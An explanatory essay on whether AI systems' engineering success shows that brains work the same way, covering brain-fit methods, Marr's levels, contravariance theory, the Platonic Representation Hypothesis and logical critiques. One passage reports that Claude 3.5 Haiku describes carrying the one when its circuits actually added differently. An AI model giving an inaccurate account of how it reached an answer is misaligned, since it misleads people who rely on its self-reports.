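# When the Engineering Success of an AI Architecture Is Evidence About Minds

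## The inference from a working machine to a working brain

People who study minds and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed ideas from each other for decades. Some of the borrowing runs from the machine to the brain. When an AI system does well at something that humans or other animals also do, such as recognizing objects, learning from reward or using language, observers conclude that brains probably work on a similar plan.

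Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, openly draws conclusions about how people understand language from the success of AI models. R&D World quotes him as saying that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models". A large part of his case is that the models work, whereas researchers who held that people understand language through symbolic rules "could never make it work". Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, is more careful. In the McGovern Institute's *Smart bots* (2023), she calls AI models "computational hypotheses for what the brain is doing", precise enough that researchers can test them against real data.

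### Engineering success and brain fit

The claim that an AI model "matches" the brain can be based on two different findings, engineering success and brain fit. Engineering success means that the system performs well on a task, such as labeling photographs, winning at Go or predicting the next word of a text, by a measure that makes no reference to any brain. Brain fit means that activity inside the model predicts activity that researchers have recorded inside a brain, using electrodes or a scanner.

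Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how researchers draw conclusions about the mind and brain from a model's performance and its resemblance to human behavior or brain activity. This inference is only as good as the finding it starts from. A high benchmark score doesn't directly show what goes on inside the model or the brain.

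### Three architectures

A system's architecture is its fixed plan, which specifies its parts, their connections and the operations they perform, as distinct from what the system learns. Many current AI systems are artificial neural networks, in which simple units add up weighted inputs from other units and pass on the result. Training adjusts the weights to improve some objective, such as the share of images the network labels correctly.

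A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes small filters over it. It applies each filter at every position, so a filter that detects vertical edges will detect them anywhere in the image. Further operations suppress weak responses and pool neighboring ones, and the result goes to the next layer. The filters start with random values. After training, the early layers respond to simple features such as edges and the later layers to more complex ones. The engineering breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labeled images, entered an annual image recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the nearest competitor, according to Quanta Magazine's *Deep Neural Networks Help to Explain Living Brains*.

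Temporal-difference learning is a rule for learning to predict reward. It fits the definition of an architecture, even though it is not a layout of units, because it fixes which quantities a system computes and how it updates them. Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* explains it with chess. The only reward comes at the end of the game, too late to help much in judging single moves, so the program predicts the final outcome at every step and learns from the changes in its prediction (plus any reward that arrives on the way). Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the method. In 1981, according to NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*, they showed that it could account for learning behavior that the older Rescorla-Wagner model could not, so its first success was in psychology. The engineering successes came later and belong to the wider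 field of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes the program AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017 as the most prominent of these successes. AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, so the temporal-difference rule can't take all the credit.

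A transformer processes a sequence, such as the words of a text. It holds a list of numbers for each word, and each layer revises every list by mixing in information from other words. How much each word contributes depends on the words themselves, and this operation is called attention. A transformer language model uses only the words so far to assign a probability to every possible next word, and it is trained mainly to make that prediction accurate. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and it achieved wide public success with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

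### What "works the same way" can mean

The claim that a brain and a machine work the same way can be trivially true or very ambitious, depending on how detailed the comparison is. The usual tool for distinguishing these cases comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) separates three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as the example.

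The top level covers what problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. The register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register might hold numbers in binary, or it might hold them as Arabic numerals and work from the rightmost digit, carrying when a column passes nine. Marr shows that the choice of representation matters by pointing out that Roman numerals would make the job much harder. The bottom level is the physical implementation, in gears, transistors or nerve cells.

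A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying the one, may be running the same algorithm as a cash register on different hardware. A language model can solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network produces a rough estimate of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, so anyone relying on its explanation would have inferred the wrong algorithm. Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, but that fraction already differs from the method taught in school.

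Marr had met the problem in his own work. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo matching, the task of pairing up points in the left and right eyes' images to recover depth. Experiments on human perception then convinced them that the brain does not use it. Similar evidence suggested that their second algorithm, published in 1979, was roughly right. Both algorithms relied on the same theory of stereo matching. The evidence that distinguished them was how they failed, since different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways near the limits of their performance or when they lack critical information.

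The interesting inference therefore concerns the middle level. Two systems share a mechanism when they carry out the same steps on the same kinds of internal representation, at a stated level of detail. The level of detail has to be stated because a loose standard would count far too many systems as sharing a mechanism. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recall in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early accounts required only some mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a computation, and a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy.

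Their own standard is causal, and a small circuit shows how it works. The circuit receives four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two answers agree. A neural network implements the circuit if some group of its units plays the part of each intermediate answer, and if tampering with either system has matching effects. Suppose one forces the circuit's second answer to "equal". The corresponding tampering in the network is to set the relevant units to the values they take when the last two inputs really are equal, and the two final outputs must then agree. In symbols:

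τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎)

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the circuit, *i* is an intervention on the network, ω translates that intervention into one on the circuit, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the circuit's terms. A network could give the right output for all sixteen possible inputs and still fail, because it computes that output differently from the circuit.

Engineers can run this test on an artificial network almost at will. Nobody has that kind of access to a living brain, so most comparisons between models and brains rely on recorded activity instead.

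### How researchers measure brain fit

The standard method begins with an animal or a person looking at many images (or hearing many sounds, or reading many sentences) while researchers record the response of each neuron, electrode or patch of tissue. They run the same stimuli through the model and note the activity of its units. Then they fit a linear map on part of the data. For each neuron they look for the weights that bring

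predicted response = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *b*

as close as possible to the recorded response, where *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the activities of the model's units, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. After that the weights stay fixed. The score depends on how well the formula predicts responses to stimuli that played no part in the fitting, which guards against a map that has merely memorized its examples.

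Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) set the pattern in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded from 168 sites in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition (the ventral stream). They chose their convolutional network for how well it recognized objects, and used neural data only to fit the linear weights that related its outputs to the recorded responses. At the typical site, the network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly double what the best comparison model predicted.

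A neuron's response to the same picture varies randomly from one presentation to the next, and "explainable" excludes this variation because no model can predict it. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach on a given set of recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that researchers must estimate it from repeated presentations, because computing it exactly would require the noise-free signal, which nobody has. One common estimate is the square root of the neuron's reliability, meaning the agreement between its average responses on two halves of the repeats. A reliability of 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 0.71, so a model whose predictions correlate with that neuron's responses at 0.6 is closer to the maximum than 0.6 alone suggests.

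The method is now used on a larger scale but has not changed much. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 models with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that saw 22,248 images. It uses ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, and drops every recording channel with a reliability of 0.3 or less, which leaves 157 of 320 channels in one animal and 141 of 256 in the other. A brain-fit score of this sort therefore describes only the part of the recording that is reliable enough to predict. The 2026 scores are plain correlations, whereas the 2014 figure is a share of variance after correction for noise, so the two cannot be compared directly.

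Testing whether a model and a brain are alike can involve a fitted map between them, because even two monkeys' brains would fail a stricter test. No neuron in one animal has a known counterpart in the next, so anyone comparing their brains needs some rule for lining them up. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a model-to-brain mapping should follow the same principles as a mapping between one individual's brain and another's. A linear map can only reweight and add up the activity of the model's units, so the harder, nonlinear part of turning pixels into something like a response to faces has to happen inside the model. But the map can also combine hundreds of units into one prediction, so a good score does not show that any single unit behaves like any single neuron.

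Engineering success and brain fit often go together. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, report that across many models of vision, hearing and language, those that do better on the AI task also tend to predict brain responses better. This is probably why people so easily infer one from the other. But there are exceptions in both directions. The 2014 experiment included an imaginary "ideal observer" with perfect access to every category label. No model could categorize better, yet it predicted IT responses significantly less well than the network did, and it explained effectively nothing in V4, the area that feeds IT. Yamins and Nayebi also note that networks with random filters and no training often predict neural responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones, so some brain fit comes with the architecture before the system can do anything useful.

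Yamins and colleagues point out that a model that predicted IT cortex perfectly would have to be good at recognizing objects, because IT cortex is. They also found that models that perform well tend to predict IT cortex well, but only "within a biologically appropriate model class". The ideal observer shows why they needed that qualification.

### How far success should move an opinion

How much, then, should engineering success alone raise one's confidence in a shared mechanism? Probability theory gives the form of the answer. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the brain and the machine share a mechanism, and the evidence is that the machine performs well. Write *p* for one's confidence beforehand, *a* for the probability of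 success if the mechanism is shared, and *b* for the probability of success if it is not. Confidence afterward should be

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose someone starts with 0.2 confidence that an architecture shares the brain's mechanism. They think it would have had a 0.6 chance of succeeding if it did, since it could still fail for want of data or computing power, and a 0.5 chance if its mechanism were quite different. The ratio of these chances is 1.2, so the architecture's success raises their confidence only to 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23. If the second chance were 0.05 instead, the ratio would be 12 and their confidence would rise to 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

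| Success if mechanism shared | Success if not shared | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.75 |

The middle row shows why the second probability matters more. Even if a brain-like machine were certain to succeed, success would be only weak evidence that a machine works like a brain if unlike machines succeed half the time. The first probability can't exceed 1, but the ratio can grow without limit as the second approaches zero. Hinton's remark about symbolic AI makes sense in these terms, because the failure of a rival approach is a reason to think that systems that work differently from us rarely succeed, and so to lower the second probability. It is a limited reason, since the approaches engineers have tried are a small and far from random sample of the possible mechanisms.

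The starting confidence also deserves some suspicion. Knowledge of the primate visual system guided the design of Yamins and colleagues' network, and observations from psychology prompted Barto and Sutton's work. Hinton says that he introduced his small language model of 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. An architecture based on ideas about the brain or mind may merit a higher prior, but its resemblance to the brain should not then be counted again as new evidence.

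Brain fit adds further evidence to the same calculation, with its own likelihood ratio. But performance and fit tend to rise together, so a successful model will often fit fairly well whatever its mechanism. If a successful model has a 0.9 chance of good fit when the mechanism is shared and a 0.6 chance when it is not, the extra ratio is only 1.5, which raises the person's probability from 0.23 to about 0.31. Good fit would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if it were rare among successful models with other mechanisms.

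Nobody has measured how often a mechanism unlike the brain's would succeed, and the main positions on the inference amount to rival estimates of that frequency. One camp thinks it is low for hard tasks because of the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can solve it and the more alike those systems are. Yamins and Nayebi defend a mathematical version of the principle, though they grant that it is "not obvious" how strongly a correlation between models and brains supports a conclusion about convergence.

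A second camp holds that a machine is nearly as likely to succeed without the brain's mechanism as with it, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, a possibility called multiple realizability. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) takes this view and concludes that behavioral benchmarks cannot reveal the brain's computational architecture, which researchers can discover only by examining brains. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) raises the same worry about neural networks, since many of them can approximate any function and training may not arrive at the brain's solution. It is more hopeful, though, because constraints on the architecture and the weights narrow down which solutions a network learns.

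On a third view, the ratio stays close to 1 for claims about the brain's actual mechanism, but success still matters because a working system is a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies this idea to language models and discusses what more a model would need to explain how people actually use language. It would have to identify, at some level of abstraction, the parts and activities that produce the human ability. Even without that, success can refute the claim that no system of that kind could do the task.

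## The view that hard tasks force similar solutions

In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, the philosopher Cao and the neuroscientist Yamins make the fullest case for inferring the brain's methods from a machine's success. They reason as biologists do about fins, which evolved separately in several lineages but are alike in the ways that matter for swimming, presumably because there are few good ways to swim. If there are also few good ways to recognize objects, a machine that recognizes them well probably does it in much the same way as primates.

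The argument needs four premises:

1. The contravariance principle is true, so hard tasks have few and similar solutions.
2. The task that the brain and the machine share is hard.
3. The demands of that task shaped the brain, rather than accidents of history.
4. The machine reached its solution by its own route, not by copying the brain.

If all four are true, the two systems probably have similar working parts in a similar arrangement, at least in the respects that matter for the task. Cao and Yamins call their approach a heuristic that will sometimes fail, and they don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

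### What "harder" means

Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain gray background, and most of them would have nothing to do with the brain. Far fewer can sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins therefore advise neuroscientists against stripped-down laboratory tasks, which allow spurious solutions.

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. The solvers of A are then a subset of the solvers of B, so A can't have more solvers than B. They call this principle a tautology.

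Harder tasks have fewer solutions by definition, but those solutions need not be more similar. Imagine ten designs for an easy task, numbered 1 to 10, where the gap between two numbers measures how different the designs are. Two different designs picked at random differ by 3.7 on average. If only designs 1 and 10 can also do the harder task, the remaining solutions differ by 9. Whether harder tasks leave more similar solutions is therefore an empirical question. A lesser limitation is that the definition ranks few pairs of tasks. Chess, for example, is neither harder nor easier than translation, because a system can do either without the other.

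For the second premise, Cao and Yamins point out that engineers tried many approaches to object recognition that failed before they found one that worked. The third premise is about evolution, and here they distinguish four possible histories:

- **Unique:** only one evolutionary path could have led to an animal that does the task.
- **Convergent:** distant lineages arrive at the ability, always with a similar form.
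- **Contingent:** several different forms could have done the task, but only one happened to evolve.
- **Multiple:** several different forms did evolve.

A machine that solves the task should resemble the brain in the unique and convergent cases, but not in the contingent or multiple ones. We can't distinguish a unique history from a contingent one by observation alone, since in both cases nature contains only one form. Cao and Yamins accept that even a structure shared by many species may have survived because of limited genetic resources or rigid development. With artificial networks, researchers can rerun the process under different constraints and see what other solutions emerge, which nobody can do with evolution.

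### The no-miracles argument

Cao and Yamins's second argument starts from the finding that convolutional networks trained only to label images also predict the responses of monkey neurons. They argue that this would be "a kind of miracle" if the networks had nothing important in common with the brain. Philosophers of science use the same reasoning to argue that successful scientific theories are probably at least roughly true.

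The model case, from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's evidence included a particular pattern of light and dark spots on X-ray photographs. Scientists knew enough about X-rays and molecules to judge that this pattern was likely if DNA resembled Watson and Crick's model and unlikely if it did not. So the likelihood ratio was high, and scientists had independent grounds for thinking so.

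The no-miracles argument works only if false theories very rarely make successful predictions. The philosopher Colin Howson objects that the argument assumes this without justifying it. Even if false theories rarely succeed, a theory that succeeds may still be unlikely to be true. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.01, is certain to predict correctly if true, and has a 0.05 chance of doing so if false, a correct prediction raises its probability only to 0.17.

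Cao and Yamins answer that these neurons are hard to predict. In the controls they cite, untrained networks, shallower networks, earlier models, the wrong layers of the right network and even neurons from other brain areas all predicted the responses less well. That is decent evidence against the idea that anything complicated would fit. But the comparison with DNA still overstates the case, because crystallographers knew what patterns various other structures would produce. The most important control here would be a machine that recognizes objects just as well by a quite different method, and none of the listed networks is clearly that. The argument also needs recordings from brains, so it can't support an inference from engineering success alone.

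### From principle to theorem

The mathematical version of the principle that Yamins and Nayebi defend concerns networks in which each layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*, then *h*′ = φ(*z*).

Here *h* is the output of the previous layer, *W* and *b* are learned, and φ is usually the function that replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU). Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's *z* into the other's for every input, without losing information. This map is an exact version of the fitted one that researchers use to measure brain fit. Strong alignment also requires each unit in one network to have a partner in the other whose activity is a constant multiple of its own.

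The first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment, and a two-unit example illustrates why. Suppose the units in network A carry the values *u* and *v*, while those in network B carry *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. A linear map turns each pair into the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, though no unit in A matches a unit in B. After the ReLU, A's output has creases along the lines *u* = 0 and *v* = 0, which form a plus sign, while B's has creases along *u* = −*v* and *u* = *v*, which form an X. A linear map can't move a crease, and it can't flatten one unless it loses information. If the next layer depends on all these creases, the two networks can't be weakly aligned there. So if two networks *are* weakly aligned at both layers, their creases must coincide, and their units must match one to one.

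This applies only to units whose creases matter. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit, or "axis", *used* if the task's inputs push its value both above and below zero and the next layer gives it some weight. They then measure difficulty by counting. For a layer of *d* units, let *m* be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given plan can do the task to a given accuracy. The theorem guarantees that

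share of units with a partner ≥ *m*/*d*.

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 700 of them, at least 70% of the layer's units have partners in the other network. If the task needs only 50, the guaranteed share drops to 5%.

That still assumes weak alignment at two neighboring layers. The second set of results, the "zippering" theorems, assumes it only at the last layer. Each value there is a weighted sum of nonlinear terms, one for each unit in the layer before. If two networks have no redundant units and their sums agree for every input, the sums must contain the same terms, apart from rare coincidences, so the units one layer back match. The networks are then weakly aligned at that layer too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier layer in turn.

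Two networks could produce the same output but differ internally if an engineer added to one of them a block of layers that does some computation and then undoes it. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimality rules out most such cases, and that the remaining ones occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

The name comes from an observation by Thobani and colleagues, who compared networks trained on the same image task from different random starting weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer.

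Real networks never agree exactly, so there is also an approximate version:

share of units matched ≥ 1 − *e*²*L*₁²*L*₂²… / ((1 − θ)²*d*).

Here *e* is the disagreement at the last layer, θ is how close a match must be to count (1 is perfect), and each *L* limits how much the disagreement can grow in one step backward. If every *L* were 2, five steps could multiply the squared disagreement by up to 1,024. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for standard architectures, so nobody yet knows whether the bound guarantees much in practice.

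### Do brains and large networks meet the conditions?

The zippering theorems require minimal networks, but large AI models have billions of weights and so seem far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi reply that *m* should be compared with the width of a layer, not the number of weights. They suspect that real networks use a moderate or high share of their units, mainly because larger models keep getting better at predicting unseen data and so must be using the extra capacity. This argument is plausible but indirect. They say a proper estimate would require experiments such as pruning units or narrowing layers.

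They speculate that evolution favors minimality in brains because it saves energy. But there is also pressure against minimality, because an animal has to keep functioning when it loses some neurons. Biologists use "degeneracy" for structurally different circuits that perform the same function, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that many consider it a foundation of the brain's robustness.

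Agreement at the last layer also requires more than giving the same answers. Two networks that give the same label to every photograph may still score the thousands of wrong labels differently. It isn't obvious what the last layer of a brain would be, and Cao and Yamins report that primates and the best networks they discuss still differ in the finer details of performance. Two systems can therefore both succeed at a task without meeting the condition that the zipper argument starts from.

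The theorems also require the networks to have comparable architectures. They allow some differences in depth and width, and the appendix extends them to transformers, where units match inside the attention and feedforward parts of each layer but not necessarily in the running total passed between layers. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Cortex has feedback too, but its cells also fire in discrete spikes, so a proof about stacks of ReLUs doesn't automatically apply to it.

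This last condition is the most serious problem for the inference from success. The difficulty measure *m* is defined for networks of a given plan. The theorems show that a hard task leaves two systems little room to differ if they already have similar plans, but not that a hard task forces the plan itself. Anyone who infers from a machine's success that the brain has the same architecture would therefore be assuming much of the conclusion. Yamins and Nayebi conclude only that convergence is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, provided that the assumptions about minimality and learning hold for real brains.

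### One function, several mechanisms

A small example shows the difference between fixing what a system does and fixing how it does it. There are 16 possible functions that take two binary inputs and return one binary output. Specifying the output for one pair of inputs leaves eight of them. Specifying it for a second pair leaves four, a third two, and a fourth one. Each added requirement makes the task harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, because any system that meets the new set of requirements also meets the previous set.

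Suppose the surviving function is XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ. One circuit for it feeds both inputs to an OR gate (1 if at least one input is 1) and a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1), then combines their results with an AND gate. Another uses four NAND gates. The first takes both inputs, the next two each combine its result with a different one of the inputs, and the last combines those two results. In effect, one of the middle gates tests whether the second input is 1 if the first is, and the other tests whether the first is 1 if the second is.

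| Inputs | NAND (both circuits) | OR (OR–NAND–AND circuit) | Middle gates (four-NAND circuit) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

No gate in the four-NAND circuit computes OR, so the other circuit's OR gate has no counterpart there, and the two circuits do not share a mechanism at the level of gates. The requirements on behavior narrow the 16 possible functions to one, but they still allow at least two compact mechanisms. They also allow infinitely many padded ones, since adding two NOT gates in a row to a wire doesn't change the circuit's output.

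Defenders of the principle can reasonably reply that XOR is about as easy as a task can be, so the principle itself predicts several solutions. They can add that the two circuits use different parts, so an engineer with only NAND gates can't build the OR–NAND–AND version as it stands. Cao and Yamins recommend using networks only just large enough for the task, which would remove still more alternatives.

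But making a task harder does not always narrow the range of solutions. Reporting whether an odd number of 101 inputs are 1 is harder than XOR by Cao and Yamins's definition, because a machine that can do it can also do XOR if 99 of the inputs stay at 0. Such a machine can be built as a chain of 100 XORs, and each link can use either XOR circuit, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ designs with no padding. The tautology still holds, since all these machines also solve XOR, though very wastefully. But among designs without waste, the harder task has more mechanisms than XOR does. A defender could reply that the choice of circuit at each link is functionally irrelevant, which is true at a coarse enough level of description. The principle is then a claim about coarse mechanisms, and its defenders have to specify how coarse the description should be.

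Even complete access to a network may not be enough to identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each one as logic gates. Because these are rival explanations of one network rather than 85 different networks, they don't refute contravariance, but they make it harder to say what counts as "the same mechanism".

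Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* reports the same for a rhythm-switching task. But Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues that roughly fits the view that hard tasks force similar solutions. Huang's team found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike, even as their weights became less alike.

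*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) complicates this view. When researchers pushed recurrent networks away from the usual solutions, the networks solved the same neuroscience-style tasks with different dynamics, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar inputs. So some of the convergence among ordinary networks comes from the training method, which favors simple solutions, while evolution and development may favor other kinds.

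### Did the machine get there on its own?

Two similar solutions are evidence about the task only if they were reached independently. Cao and Yamins rely on this when they say that "independent paths", one from evolution and one from computer vision, led to similar solutions. In a footnote, they qualify this by noting that the engineers behind the best models knew hardly any neuroscience and cared about winning contests, but may have been using models "inspired by people who were inspired decades earlier by neuroscience".

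How much borrowing from the brain matters depends on which features engineers copied. If they copied a hierarchy of local filters, for example, finding one in both the network and the brain is not new evidence that hard tasks force similar solutions. Networks with that feature kept winning contests, which adds a little evidence, since useless borrowings tend to disappear. But their success shows that the feature helps without ruling out other solutions.

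However, nobody copied the learned weights. When a network trained on photographs develops edge detectors like those in early visual cortex, the match is evidence about what the task requires of a system with that layout, but not evidence that the task requires the layout itself.

Vision transformers provide a better test of this view than earlier architectures because their design comes from machine translation and they move spatial information around quite differently from convolutional networks. Yamins and Nayebi report that the layers of the two kinds of network still correspond in a structured way, which supports the claim that hard visual tasks favor certain representations. But the success of vision transformers weakens the claim that these tasks require a convolutional architecture.

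Even so, successful models are not independent pieces of evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) acknowledges that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push their systems toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The available hardware also favors some designs over others.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

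The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is related to the contravariance principle but makes a stronger claim. Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks with different objectives, data and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their explanations restates the contravariance principle, saying that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They add that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that deep networks are biased toward simple ones.

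They also prove convergence for an idealized world. Certain learners, which practice telling apart observations that occur together from random pairs, end up with a measure of similarity that satisfies

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions have the same probabilities, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions are not like that. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech.

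Huh and colleagues tested the idea by comparing nearest neighbors. For each captioned picture, they found the pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the captions that a language model places closest to its caption, then measured the overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

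Four papers from 2026 disagree about what, if anything, is converging. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider layers inflate some similarity scores, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues estimated chance levels by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one global measure of similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs they represent as close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

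Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbors agree in detail. The original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so a picture's nearest neighbors could be quite unlike it. With ten neighbors, overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the comparison set grew to 15 million. Pairs of models that handle the same type of input stayed far more alike. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. Koepke and colleagues think that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also cite Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment depends on how much information the two types of input share.

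*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked at links instead of neighborhoods. It computed, for each model, the shortest network of links that joins all the samples, and found that models increasingly agree on which samples are linked, even across the whole set. They agree much less on the exact distances.

The newest of the four papers, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), argues that the other three disagree partly because they apply tests of different strictness. About 88% of the links that You and colleagues' models share join a sample to its nearest neighbor, so that test mostly repeats the neighbor test. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbors among millions of samples lie much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Gröger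 and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers can remove the global trend. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend across language-model sizes kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

These results bear only indirectly on brains. Yamins and Nayebi point out that contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns different tasks in the same world, where we should expect much less agreement. A low score between text and image models is therefore not strong evidence against contravariance. Strong convergence would limit what we could learn about the brain's architecture, because if quite different architectures all arrive at the same representation, finding that representation in a brain does not show which of those architectures the brain has.

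## The view that success says nothing about mechanism

The convergence argument depends on the assumption that hard tasks have few solutions. Critics reply that nobody has established this for the tasks that brains and machines share, and that without that assumption, a machine's success is compatible with almost any mechanism. Guest and Martin make this objection most formally. They translate claims from the research literature into logic and find that many lend themselves to a familiar fallacy.

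### A conditional that nobody believes

Let P be the statement that a model correlates with human behavior or brain activity, and let Q be the statement that the model does what humans do, in the sense of working the same way. Guest and Martin find researchers arguing like this:

1. If P, then Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in its premises. Guest and Martin propose that nobody explicitly believes the first premise about a system as complex as the brain. Scientists who model cognition usually treat a good fit as necessary but not sufficient, because unrelated things can correlate. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper in which the activity of mouse neurons correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

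They defend the converse conditional, that if Q, then P. A model that works as people do will correlate with data from people. But this conditional and P together don't imply Q, and concluding Q from them is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained makes the same mistake, because a street-cleaning truck would also have left it wet.

In Guest and Martin's argument, P is a match with human data. The objection applies more strongly to inferences from engineering success, which is a weaker starting point because a system can top a benchmark without making human-like errors or predicting any brain activity.

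They also point out that researchers count a network's matches with human behavior in its favor but rarely count mismatches against it. For example, tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers rarely conclude from such failures that the network is the wrong kind of model. They say instead that it needs different training or an extra component.

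The conditional that Guest and Martin defend implies the opposite asymmetry. If a shared mechanism guarantees a match, a mismatch refutes the claim that the mechanism is shared, but a match doesn't prove it. Real mismatches are harder to interpret. The network may have misclassified the panda because of its training images rather than its architecture, in which case it is reasonable to fix the training. But anyone who blames the failures on training should also ask how much of the success came from training.

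Under probability theory, if a match is evidence for a shared mechanism, a mismatch must be evidence against it. Suppose someone starts with 0.2 confidence in a shared mechanism and expects a match with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.6 if it is not. A match should raise their confidence to 0.27, and a mismatch should lower it to 0.06.

### Multiple realizability

Guest and Martin reject the first conditional mainly because of multiple realizability. They illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and keep the same time, although one contains clockwork and the other a chip. You can learn nothing about the inside of one by opening the other. Someone who reasoned by analogy from the clockwork clock would wrongly conclude that digital clocks need winding.

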